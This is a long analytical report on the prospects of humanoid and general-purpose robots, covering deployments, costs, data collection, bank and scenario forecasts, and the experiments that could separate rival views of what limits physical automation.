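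Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said in February 2025 that the company would start testing robots in homes that year. Figure had built at least 350 of its newer Figure 03 robots by April 2026, but it had not disclosed how many it had deployed or where. The public evidence of its robots' work is therefore much stronger for BMW than for homes.

Some Chinese households are buying humanoids for companionship. UBTech's U1, a lifelike robot meant to provide emotional support, had more than 5,300 pre-orders on one shopping site by late June 2026. DoNews quotes some humanoid buyers who were pleasantly surprised and others who found a different model more like a toy. It also reports that social media stories about robot housekeepers were often fictional or exaggerated.

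Makers disagree about when robots will do chores. Musk said in November 2026 that Optimus could take out rubbish, wash dishes and put them away by itself within 12 to 18 months, according to 钛媒体's *车企造机器人，鸿沟比想象的大*. He also promised an unscripted demonstration in one to two months, so the first test of this forecast is due by late January 2027. Gasgoo's *Beyond the Wheel, the Iron Men Set Out* reports that the carmaker Changan expects to move into home robots only after 2030. An executive at the phone maker vivo, which chose to start with homes, thinks the kind of robot people imagine is at least ten years away.

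### Chinese carmakers lower their sights

Chinese carmakers began 2026 with large plans for humanoids. BYD aimed to use 20,000 of them within the company that year, according to City News Service's *China Automakers Parlay Smart Car Technologies to Humanoid Robots*. It is unclear whether BYD came close to that number.

By November, XPeng had lowered its expectations for when its Iron robot would enter mass production and what jobs it would do. In October it still planned mass production by the end of the year, according to TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026). Six weeks later its chief executive said production would start in January 2027, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Earlier reports that Iron had entered mass production probably refer to the small trial run that began in July. XPeng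 will therefore miss its year-end target, but only by a few weeks if the new date holds.

A year after the factory trial in which Iron tightened screws, XPeng plans to start it as a trainee sales assistant in its own showrooms. Later jobs include training, livestreaming and hosting events. These roles depend on walking, talking and recognising people, and require much less handling of objects than factory work. The chief executive said Iron's hands were at an early stage and that it was best at stable, repetitive tasks. "It certainly won't be a perfect employee," he added, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). He now expects wider household use around 2029 or later, once robots are safe and can do practical tasks.

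Other carmakers are cautious for similar reasons, or have chosen cheaper ways to take part. Geely tested UBTech's humanoids on sorting and moving boxes, but told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key work on its assembly line. NIO prefers to invest in a robotics start-up rather than build its own humanoid.

Expectations have fallen, but carmakers are still investing in robots. More than 20 were entering robotics in September, according to Xinhua's *샤오펑·리샹·BYD까지...中 자동차기업, 로봇산업에 앞다퉈 진출* (2026). XPeng's 2026 spending on robot research is approaching 3 billion yuan (more than $400 million), and nearly 10,000 people from its car business support the work.

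Start-ups have cut back much more sharply. In *400家具身智能公司，集体进入“过日子”时代*, 邱 (2026) reports that companies have cancelled orders for AI processors and that some Shenzhen robot makers have failed to pay wages for two or three months. An employee of MagicLab said it had cut more than half its staff. Its robots had performed at China's televised Spring Festival Gala that winter, according to Caixin's *China’s Humanoid Robot Boom Faces Reality Check* (2026). The immediate cause is a shortage of investment, but one investor expects the slump to last until 2028 unless there is a breakthrough in robots' "brains" or stock markets reopen to new listings.

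### The reply that early robots gather data

Makers and their investors say early humanoids don't have to do enough work to justify their cost, because their main purpose is to gather experience. Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, argues that robot models need data that only a large number of robots in use can collect. Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association thinks carmakers are well placed to collect it, since they can test robots in their own plants and use the recorded data to improve them. *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human* (Rai, 2026) reports that companies had sent thousands of humanoids to logistics hubs, battery factories and other sites by August 2026.

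When Reuters visited a training centre in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou in April 2026, about a dozen people in headsets were steering some of the centre's 100-plus UBTech humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packaging noodles. An experienced trainer got one usable movement in 50 attempts, and a novice got one in 300. A staff member said the robots could do simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed but might catch up in two to three years.

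Those rates greatly affect earnings. An executive told 邱 that foreign model companies offer about $100 for an hour of data from real robots. If they pay only for usable recordings, and one attempt in 50 is usable, an hour of work by a trainer and a robot earns about $2. Failed attempts could also have some value, since a policy can learn from mistakes, but three employees acknowledged that the subsidised centre had no clear path to profit.

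Buyers can also get data recorded without a robot, which the same executive put at a little over 100 yuan (about $15) an hour. In the industrial park Rai visited, a worker was filming himself folding sheets and picking up cushions. The higher price of robot data suggests that buyers find it more useful, but it has to be about seven times as useful per hour to justify the difference.

Analyst Poe Zhao cites industry estimates that the sector has about 500,000 hours of high-quality data and needs 100 million. The 500,000 figure looks low, since Generalist AI alone had collected that much by April. If all 5,900 robots shipped for research and data in the first half of 2026 each recorded 2,000 hours a year, reaching 100 million hours would take more than eight years. It would take over 400 years if only one hour in 50 were usable. Larger fleets and better trainers would shorten these times considerably.

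The variety of the recordings matters as well as their number. If the correlation between recordings from one workstation (ρ) is 0.2, the survey formula implies that they can never give more information than five independent recordings, however many there are. Figure's model may therefore have learned little about other jobs from the handling of 90,000 sheet-metal parts. Xiaomi's rise from 90% to 98% shows that robots can improve at a job they practise, but not that the practice helps them with other jobs.

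A company could test the makers' argument by training two copies of the same policy, one with its fleet's recordings and one without, and running both in workplaces that neither has seen. If the recordings are valuable, the copy trained with them should need clearly less help, and each new site should take fewer demonstrations to set up than the last. Unitree's factory robots still needed retraining for every new task in August, so its early deployments had not yet produced that benefit.

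## What the rival views imply for forecasts of physical automation

Forecasts of physical automation depend on costs as well as on how well robots reason. A robot that needs retraining for every new task can still pay for itself if it repeats each task often enough. For better reasoning to lead to automated work, a robot has to be capable of a task, fast enough and cheap enough. Makers then have to build enough of them, and employers or households have to choose to use them.

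The camps expect the main delay at different points in this chain. The table gives a rough date by which robots would be doing a wide range of paid physical work under each view.

| View | Where the main delay lies | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| General multimodal scaling | Speed and cost of running large models | 2029 to 2033 |
| Large robot datasets | Capability in unfamiliar places | 2028 to 2030 |
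| Simulation and synthetic data | Capability with soft or slippery objects | Around 2030 |
| New predictive architectures | Capability, until a new design arrives | 2033 to 2035 |
| Touch, hardware and reliability | Number of durable, safe robots | After 2035 |

Most of these dates are extrapolated from narrower claims. Lee calls Google's RT-2, announced in 2023, the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, and capable software agents arrived about five years after GPT-3. The same interval would put capable robots in 2028, and Levine's median for a robot that can run a house is 2030. LeCun expects a new paradigm between January 2028 and January 2030, and adding five years of development gives 2033 to 2035. The last date is Brooks's. The range for general scaling comes from the cost example below. Supporters of simulation have offered no date, so the one given here for their view is little more than a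 guess.

Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, written before GPT-6 Astra, supports the view that capability will cause the delay. It identifies transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without extensive retraining, as the main bottleneck. Robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Epoch AI considers this less serious because robots can work 20 hours a day. Over seven days, that is 3.5 times a 40-hour week, enough to offset a threefold slowdown but not a tenfold one. Slowness also raises costs, because each task uses up more of the robot's working life.

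### Forecasts from banks, economists and scenario writers

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast for humanoids several times. Its *Global automation humanoid robot the AI accelerant* forecast a market of at least $6 billion within 10 to 15 years. Goldman Sachs (2024) raised the figure to $38 billion by 2035, with 1.4 million robots, citing faster progress in AI. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the bank raised its 2035 forecast again, to about $138 billion and 6.5 million robots, according to 龙 in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*.

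The first of those reports also gave a best case of $154 billion by 2035, if makers overcame every hurdle of design, technology, price and public acceptance. The bank's main forecast is now only about 10% below that, so it leaves little room for a long delay in physical reasoning.

Astra's robot trials have not changed Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2035. 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026), an AI-written summary of a later report from the bank, again puts global shipments that year at almost 6.5 million robots. Factories and other businesses would test the robots from 2027 to 2029, and large-scale use would begin between 2030 and 2035. Either the bank had already assumed progress like Astra's, or it thinks something other than reasoning limits shipments.

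The bank raised its 2026 forecast from 51,000 robots to 75,000, which may be too high. By Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship more than twice as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third to reach that total. The forecast is much more plausible by the broader Chinese count.

Even if the 2035 forecast came true, robots would do only a small share of the world's work. If shipments grew steadily from the 890,000 that Goldman Sachs expects in 2030, makers would ship about 18 million robots from 2030 to 2035. Suppose all of them still worked in 2035, each for 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed. Each would then do the work of one full-time employee, and together they would do the work of 4% of the 450 million manufacturing workers counted in Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026).

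Other forecasts differ widely. Barclays expects a humanoid market of $30 billion to $200 billion by 2035, according to iStart's *AI gets physical*, a range wide enough to be consistent with almost all of the rival views. *Physical AI, part 2* (Huskey and Cook, 2026) reports a Bank of America projection that three billion humanoids could be in use by 2060, which presumably requires robots that can work in ordinary homes. *Android Dreams* (2025), a scenario informed by its author's experience with Tesla's Optimus and at Dyna, has AI-controlled robots producing half of the world's GDP by 2045. The scenario assumes that new AI methods already offer a clear path to general physical intelligence.

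Forecasts that start from today's prices predict much slower automation. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

This forecast is very sensitive to how fast prices fall. *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) gives a rate of about 3% a year, which would cut prices by about 70% over forty years. At 15% a year, the same cut would take seven or eight years. Faster declines do happen. Goldman Sachs cited a 40% reduction in the cost of materials when it raised its forecast in 2024.

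Anthropic published its study almost four weeks after Astra's release but based its projection on the historical trend. The study found that robots learn to do about 2% of the remaining physical work each year. At that pace, they would need 34 years to learn half of what is left. A general model that could pick up new jobs quickly would break this trend and might make robots cheaper to install.

Business leaders seem to expect such a break. 龙 reports a Goldman Sachs survey in which about 40% of executives expected general-purpose robots to automate at least 10% of workflows within three to five years. The survey and Anthropic's study measure different things, since a company can automate a workflow without robots becoming cheaper for most tasks in the economy. Still, both can be right only if robots spread well beyond the few tasks where they now compete.

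Two well-known works from 2025 start from AI that can do research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and then direct a rapid build-up of robots. Physical reasoning is not a separate obstacle in this scenario, because superhuman AI researchers would solve it too. GPT-6 Astra's robot trials give that assumption some support, although OpenAI may have had to train its later models deliberately on robot tasks.

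*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes an expansion that could start without capable robots, because AI would first direct human workers, who have the dexterity that robots lack. Later, robot factories would build more robots and could double their number about once a year. If humanoid output doubled every year from about 60,000 in 2026, it would reach 6.5 million in 2033, only two years before Goldman Sachs expects it to. The forecasts differ more on later growth, which Forethought expects to speed up, whereas Goldman Sachs's figures imply a slowdown from about 86% a year before 2030 to 49% a year afterwards.

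### Playground's one-year extrapolation

Playground makes the boldest near-term forecast. At the pace since September, success on RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks would rise from one in ten to nine in ten by November 2027, and the cost per completed task would fall to about $12 "purely by failing less". The arithmetic is simple:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate

At today's $11.50 an attempt, a success rate of 90% gives about $13.

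The predicted success rate is harder to justify. On Playground's index, the leading system's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. At the faster pace, they would double about ten times in a year. For the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds of completing a task would have to increase 81-fold, or a little over six doublings. Playground's forecast therefore implies that each doubling on its index comes with about 0.6 of a doubling in the odds of completing these tasks. Its slower scenario implies nearly the same ratio.

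We can use that ratio to check how much the forecast depends on its starting date. The middle row below shows the same method applied to the index as of early November, just before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

| Pace over the next year | Index odds double every | Success rate by November 2027 | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year trend | 5 months | about 25% | $46 |
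| Late August to early November 2026 | about 3 months | about 40% | $29 |
| Since September 2026 | 5 weeks | about 90% | $13 |

Those two releases raised the projected success rate from about 40% to about 90%. Three months of data show that the leading models improved quickly, but that is too short a period to distinguish a steady exponential trend from a single large jump. Dedicated robot models stayed on the slower two-year trend throughout.

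For Playground's forecast to come true, AI companies would have to produce more than four further gains as large as November's within a year. If November's gains came from fine-tuning general models for robots, as Playground believes, the companies may have made the easiest improvements first. They may also have only just begun to spend heavily on this fine-tuning.

Gains on the index would also have to carry over to the tasks the leading model now fails. An average success rate of 10% could mean that it completes every task occasionally, or that it completes a few reliably and never completes the rest. Becoming more reliable at tasks it can already do would help much less in the second case.

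The cost per attempt would also have to stay near $11.50. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changes to the harness that raised the success rate also more than tripled the cost per attempt. Model prices could fall enough to offset this, so the cost forecast could be wrong in either direction. A success rate of 90% by November 2027 is possible, but a rate nearer the middle of the table seems more likely.

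### What a two-minute task costs

If a person who costs $30 an hour to employ can do a task in two minutes, the task costs $1. A robot at $12 per task would cost 12 times as much, even if it never failed.

When a robot does fail, a person has to notice, walk over and finish the job. If that takes four minutes, each rescue costs $2. For a robot that makes one attempt before someone steps in, the average cost is

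cost per task = a + (1 − p)·r

where a is the price of an attempt, p is the success rate and r is the cost of a rescue.

| Price of an attempt | Cost at 70% success | Cost at 90% success | Cost at 99% success | Success rate needed to match a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | $12.60 | $12.20 | $12.02 | Impossible |
| $1.00 | $1.60 | $1.20 | $1.02 | 100% |
| $0.80 | $1.40 | $1.00 | $0.82 | 90% |
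| $0.50 | $1.10 | $0.70 | $0.52 | 75% |
| $0.10 | $0.70 | $0.30 | $0.12 | 55% |

At Playground's projected success rate of 90%, the robot is worth using only if each attempt costs less than 80 cents. If every failure also broke a $5 plate, a robot that costs 80 cents an attempt would need to succeed 97% of the time.

Playground's $12 covers only the model, not the robot. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) explains why estimates of a robot's hourly cost vary so much. The $2 figure leaves out the price of the machine, while the highest figures reflect early deployments with few working hours and a lot of human supervision. In the paper's own example, a $90,000 industrial robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs about $12 an hour, including maintenance.

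At $12 an hour, three minutes of robot time costs 60 cents. For the total to stay within 80 cents, the model could cost no more than 20 cents an attempt, 1/58 of today's cost. If Playground's success rate arrived on schedule in November 2027 and model prices then fell tenfold each year, the robot would break even in 2029, or in 2033 if prices only halved each year.

Humanoids are harder to make cost-competitive. Agility's filing for its planned stock market listing puts the cost of its next robot at roughly $400,000 over five years. That is about $40 an hour with one daily shift, or $20 with two. Three minutes at $20 an hour costs $1, so even with a free model and no failures, this robot would only match the cost of the person in the example.

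Agility compares its robot with a $30-an-hour worker and calculates that the robot becomes cheaper after about 2,700 hours a year. But JPMorgan estimates that matching one person's output currently takes about two humanoids. If so, each robot would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or nearly 15 hours every day, to be cheaper than the worker.

Faster work would lower the cost of robot time per job. *ACAP* (2026) tested software that lets coding agents carry out parts of a job in parallel. The average time across eight real-robot jobs, such as sorting batteries and putting flowers in a vase, fell from about 20 minutes to 13. Jobs whose steps must follow a strict order would probably gain less.

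### Why single-purpose machines may come first

An employer can avoid most of the model's cost by paying for its reasoning once. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent wrote a separate program for each of eight tasks on real robot arms, requesting demonstrations or testing ideas in simulation as needed. The finished programs then ran without the agent and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials. Their average times ranged from about one minute to 2.3 minutes, depending on the task.

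If such a program did the two-minute task in two minutes on a robot costing $12 an hour, each run would cost 40 cents. Rescuing the 8% of runs that failed would add 16 cents, for a total of 56 cents, compared with $1 for the person. If the program cost $1,000 to develop, it would pay for itself after about 2,300 runs. A warehouse that did the task 500 times a day would recover the cost within a week, whereas a household that did it once a day would need more than six years.

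This example favors the robot, because a person can do some of the tested tasks much faster. If plugging in a charger, one of those tasks, takes a person ten seconds, the labor costs only 8 cents.

An agent can also fail to develop a working program. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that control robots, describes programs that took 1.5 to 45 hours to first succeed. Inserting an Ethernet plug remained unsolved after 240 hours unless an agent stayed in control. In the charger experiments, a program that the agent had refined only in simulation failed all 30 real trials because the simulated camera images were too clean. When the agent could switch between simulation and the real robot, the resulting program succeeded in all 30.

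Purpose-built machines save even more by changing the task. Activant Capital describes the LaserWeeder, a tractor-pulled machine that destroys 100,000 weeds an hour with lasers. A humanoid that pulled one weed every two seconds would remove 1,800 an hour, so it would take about 55 humanoids to match the machine. Restaurants similarly use dishwashers, which need no understanding of how a person scrubs a plate.

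Employers can also arrange a workplace around a machine with limited skills. Epoch AI reports that Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot unloads heavy boxes from containers apparently faster than people, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right place. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. Jobs that mostly involve moving around are even easier to automate, because small errors matter less.

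Goldman Sachs therefore forecasts an autonomous vehicle market of about $415 billion in 2035, three times its figure for humanoids, according to AllMind's *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035*. Autonomous vehicles also give reason for caution about forecast dates. Waymo needed more than a decade to turn working prototypes into an expanding service, and General Motors' Cruise lost more than $10 billion trying to do the same.

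General-purpose robots have the advantage where no single task repeats often enough to justify its own machine, as in homes, repair work and small workshops. Epoch AI notes that they could also bring automation to businesses too small for a custom assembly line.

General models may still affect factories and warehouses first, because they can cheaply write specialised programs for ordinary robot arms. Forecasts that count only humanoid robots would miss this kind of automation.

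## Observations that would tell the rival forecasts apart

If a general model writes a program for a factory arm, debugs it in a simulator and corrects it with a few human demonstrations, supporters of general scaling, simulation and robot data can all claim the success. The result helps to choose between them only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

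new odds of A against B = old odds × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

P(result | A) is the probability of the result if camp A is right. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When this ratio equals 1, even an impressive result leaves the odds unchanged.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a reader thinks the robot-data camp is twice as likely to be right as the general-scaling camp. A laboratory then puts a much stronger general model into a robot policy without changing the robot data, and the policy fails half as often in unfamiliar kitchens. Suppose this result had a 20% chance if robot data is the main limit, and a 70% chance if general ability is.

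2 × 0.20 / 0.70 = 0.57

Leaving the other camps aside, the reader now gives the robot-data camp a 36% chance of being right, down from 67%. If the failures had not halved, the odds would have been 2 × 0.80 / 0.30 = 5.3, and the chance would have risen to 84%. The experiment is worth running because either outcome would change the reader's estimate.

Suppose the leading model gains ten points on a spatial benchmark. Nearly everyone expects scores to rise, so the probabilities of this gain under the two forecasts might be 90% and 95%, and the odds between them would move only from 2:1 to 1.9:1. Gains on five benchmarks at once would add little evidence, because the same new model produced all five scores.

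Humanoid unit counts are even less informative, because every camp can expect strong sales of robots that need little dexterity.

The number of trials matters too. If one camp predicts an 80% success rate and another predicts 60%, eight successes in ten trials favour the first by 2.5 to 1, and eighty in a hundred favour it by more than 9,000 to 1. Odds that large are not credible, because the comparison itself may be flawed. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw would produce the same result even if the second camp were right, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. Beyond a few dozen trials, removing flaws is usually more useful than adding trials.

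### Six tests and what each camp expects

In the table, "likely" means a probability of about 75%, "even" 50% and "unlikely" 25%. The entries are inferences from each camp's arguments, because forecasts for these tests are hard to find.

| Result | General scaling | Robot data | Simulation | New architectures | Touch and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger general model, with robot data held fixed, halves failures in unfamiliar places | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
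| Ten times more robot hours, with the base model held fixed, halve failures in unfamiliar places | Even | Likely | Even | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A policy trained only in simulation matches one trained on real recordings at a contact-rich task | Even | Unlikely | Likely | Even | Unlikely |
| A predictive architecture beats a general model at equal computing cost | Unlikely | Even | Even | Likely | Even |
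| Adding touch halves a policy's failures at contact-rich tasks | Unlikely | Unlikely | Even | Even | Likely |
| Newer models gain as much on an unpublished spatial benchmark as on published ones | Likely | Even | Even | Unlikely | Even |

If one camp calls a result likely and another calls it unlikely, the odds favoring the first camp over the second triple if the result happens and fall to a third if it doesn't. The odds between two camps with the same entry don't change either way, so the touch test, for instance, can't separate general scaling from robot data.

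### A stronger model or more robot data

*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest experiment to the first test. The researchers built robot policies on frozen vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, and trained an action expert of the same design on the same demonstrations for each. On simulated tabletop tasks with altered objects and scenes, the policy with the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best of the others. It therefore reduced failures by about a fifth, well short of half.

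Size may not explain even that gain. Performance did not improve steadily between 2 and 32 billion parameters, and one family's score fell from 29.3% to 22.8%. The jump came only with the 552-billion-parameter model, which belongs to a different family. In another simulator, that model also supplied 568 tokens per observation, compared with 212 for the others, so its action expert may have had more visual detail.

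On a real robot that had to plug in a phone charger, the largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and a 2-billion-parameter model in 4. If the two were equally good, a gap that wide would still occur about 6% of the time. A third policy, which used the vision-language part of π0.5, succeeded in 8. π0.5 is much smaller than the largest model, but Physical Intelligence had trained it on large amounts of robot data. Robot pretraining therefore achieved almost as much as an enormous increase in size, so both camps can cite the experiment.

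Freezing the models also complicates the comparison. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang and colleagues found that freezing the vision encoder cut one small model's success in a simulator from 48% to 24%. Another model's success with a frozen encoder rose from 28% to 46% when they first trained the encoder to help predict robot movements. The small models in Yu and colleagues' experiment might have done much better with the same training.

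*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) also changed only the base model underneath the policy, and reports gains of 7.6 to 21.4 points. Those gains came from further pretraining aimed at robot control, so they show that the base model matters, but not that its general ability does. A proper first test still needs two models from one family, neither previously trained on robot data. Each must be fully adapted to the same recordings and tried several hundred times in real, unfamiliar places.

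The second test has had more attention. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), AgiBot's research team trained a world-action model on 300 to 30,000 hours of manipulation data. Everything except the image encoder was trained from scratch, so little of the model's performance could come from general pretraining. The model then attempted 100 tasks on real robots in unfamiliar scenes, without extra training on those tasks. On one type of robot, its success rate rose from 17.1% to 44.1% as the training data increased.

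Failures therefore fell from 83% to 56% over a hundredfold increase in data, or by about 18% for each tenfold step. By the threshold in the table, this result counts against the robot-data camp. AgiBot's other finding is more favorable to the camp. Success on a skill had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of the data that covered it, as one would expect if the skill comes from the recordings themselves.

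The choice of test scenes can determine whether more video appears to help. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) increased first-person human video from 100 to 50,000 hours. Success stayed between 87% and 89% in familiar conditions but rose from 49.1% to 73.2% in new scenes.

How developers label the data also matters. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed while increasing the amount of human video, and each average covers 60 real attempts.

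| Method of labelling the video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand motion | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
| The project's own method | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

With hand-motion labels, success at a task with cups fell from 20 of 20 attempts to 8 of 20 between the last two columns. Chance variation between attempts can't explain a drop that large, but variation between training runs might. Training several models at each data size would show whether it did.

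More data also tends to bring more computation. In *SWAM* (2026), the version trained on about 90,000 hours of video also trained for four times as many steps as the version trained on about 22,500 hours. Fixing the number of steps creates a different problem, because a small dataset then repeats so often that the model memorises it. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports this for its two smallest datasets, where the error on new recordings first fell and then rose. The fairest comparison would give each version the same maximum number of steps and use its best saved copy, chosen using separate trials.

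*HumanScale* (2026) claims in its title that first-person human video can outperform real-robot data for pretraining, and it compares equal hours of each. If this advantage holds for completed tasks as well as for prediction error, the robot-data camp would be right that recordings of physical work are the missing ingredient, but wrong that robots are needed to make them.

### Simulation and prediction at matched cost

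It is hard to find trials that compare a policy trained only in simulation with one trained on real recordings of the same contact task. The peg-insertion study came close, but the policies it compared were all trained in simulation. Commercial developers have little reason to train on simulated and real data separately. In *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), for example, physics simulation supplies 3.9% of about 37,000 hours of training data, generated video supplies 11.2%, and the rest comes from robots, handheld grippers and people.

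A good version of this test would give two teams the same robot, the same budget and four weeks. One team would spend the money on processors and engineers, and the other would spend it on operators. The task should include something that bends or slips, such as fitting a rubber hose onto a wet pipe, because simulators already do well with rigid pegs.

The architecture test is still incomplete because the RoboJEPA experiments included no general model with the same compute budget. Zholus and colleagues found that their predictor improved predictably with scale when it used the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but not when it used V-JEPA 2. The encoder evidently matters a lot, so a fair comparison has to count the compute used to train it. It should also count the compute the finished system uses for each decision. Zholus and colleagues released their models and code, so an outside laboratory could run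 the comparison.

*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) covers part of the question. It used one recipe, with no robot pretraining, to turn vision-language models and image generators into robot policies. The best policy, built on an image generator, scored 93.1% on a simulated benchmark. But the study started from finished models, so it didn't control for how much their makers had spent on them, and none of those models was a JEPA.

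AgiBot's team compared frozen encoders more directly. It trained the same small network on each encoder's output to work out a robot's movements from images taken before and after. The error with V-JEPA 2.1 was less than half that with SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match pictures with text. This favours the new-architecture camp's view that captions teach the wrong details. But DINOv3, which learns without captions and is not a JEPA, did even better. The comparison is also limited because SigLIP 2 divided the image more coarsely and all 400 training samples came from one shelf-tidying task.

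### With and without touch

Touch has the best controlled evidence of the six. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute (2026) trained the same kind of policy on the same demonstrations with and without two inexpensive touch pads, then ran 1,000 real-world attempts. On three tasks they also removed the robot's wrist camera. The table shows success rates for five of their tasks.

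| Task | No wrist camera, no touch | No wrist camera, touch | Wrist camera, no touch | Wrist camera and touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |
| Put a straw through a lid | – | – | 43% | 65% |
| Place a rigid block | – | – | 60% | 60% |

Touch more than halved failures with the bag and the whiteboard when the robot had no wrist camera, but it didn't reduce failures by that much on any of these five tasks when the camera was added. Touch clearly helps, but the size of the benefit depends on how well the robot could already see, so advocates of touch and their critics can each cite some of these results. Yang and colleagues used one robot, one training run per condition and a policy with only 57 million parameters. A larger model might depend less on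 touch, or make better use of it.

There is some evidence for the second possibility. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) gave the general model touch readings while it inserted a tube into a hole. The model succeeded in 99% of 100 test set-ups with touch and 31% without. When the tube met an obstruction, Astra used the readings to try new angles, whereas without them it repeated nearly the same attempt. This strongly supports the claim that cameras miss important information. It also supports general scaling, because a model sold mainly for computer work could interpret the touch readings.

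The sensor alone accounts for only part of the gain in some systems. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), adding touch readings to the policy's other inputs raised success on four tasks from 59% to 69%. Redesigning how the network combined touch with vision produced nearly all of the further rise to 95%, and training it to predict future touch added only about one point. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) found that prediction mattered much more. Success was 26% with vision alone, 42% with touch as an input, and 70% when the model also learned to predict touch. Learning to predict, which the new-architecture camp favours, therefore accounts for much of the gain in the second system but very little in the first.

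In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a policy trained with touch but run from cameras alone succeeded in about 78% of attempts across four simulated tasks. Its success rate fell by 19 points when the camera conditions changed. If this approach works on real robots, then Brooks is right that recordings need to include touch, but robots may not need touch-sensitive hands. A fifth test could separate these claims by comparing three versions of the same policy: one with no touch, one with touch only in training, and one with touch throughout.

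### A sealed spatial benchmark

Models can score well on a published benchmark because its questions, or very similar ones, were in their training data. A benchmark written after a model was finished rules this out for that model. Humanity's Sixth Sense came close to meeting that condition in October 2026, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra before the results appeared. But it gave only one result for each model, and later scores will be harder to interpret now that the benchmark is known.

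*MultihopSpatial* has a different weakness. Lee and colleagues had people write every question, but the photographs came from public collections that models have probably been trained on. Their scoring partly compensates by requiring a box drawn around the right object as well as a correct answer. With the box required, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7% to 40.6%, and GPT-5.2's score on the hardest questions fell from 45.8% to 9.4%. These drops are an upper limit on lucky answers, because a model can also lose points for drawing the box badly.

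Two sealed sets of equal difficulty would give a cleaner measure. The testers would take new photographs, write both sets, and use one on an older and a newer model that were both complete by then. Comparing the gain with the gain on a published benchmark of similar difficulty gives a rough estimate of how much is specific to the published one:

benchmark-specific gain = (published score, new − old) − (sealed score, new − old)

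If the published score rose by 30 points and the sealed score by 18, about 12 points of the published gain came from leaked questions or practice at that style of question. The second set would stay unused until the next generation of models. Testers should run open models on their own computers where they can, because sending questions to a company's servers partly exposes them.

### What blurs the results

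When training data is undisclosed, observers can mistake the effect of one camp's favored ingredient for that of another's. Wu and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 on four kinds of robot. It succeeded in only 3% to 6% of attempts on three of them, well behind π0.5, but matched π0.5 at 14% on the fourth, the Galaxea R1 Pro. They attribute this to the large amount of data from that robot in GR00T's pretraining. An observer who didn't know about that data might have credited the model's design. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the equivalent check on GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor who reported only how many hours of robot data each model was trained on would remove much of the doubt without exposing trade secrets.

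Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. At low reasoning effort, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 17.5% with its standard harness and 98.0% with one that preserved the model's reasoning. Comparing an older model in the first harness with a newer one in the second could therefore show a gain of about 80 points that came entirely from the harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores for this reason, and robot benchmarks could do the same.

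Hybrid systems are harder to use as evidence for one forecast over another. *UniWAM* joins a vision-language model to a video generator and trains them on real robot data, simulated robot data, human video and 8.3 million questions about images. Every camp except touch and hardware can claim some credit for its success. Removing one ingredient at a time doesn't determine how much credit each deserves, because what an ingredient adds depends on which others are present, as Yu and colleagues' results on one set of simulated tasks show.

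| | 5 demonstrations per task | 50 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2-billion-parameter model | 39.4% | 85.6% |
| 552-billion-parameter model | 77.4% | 95.4% |

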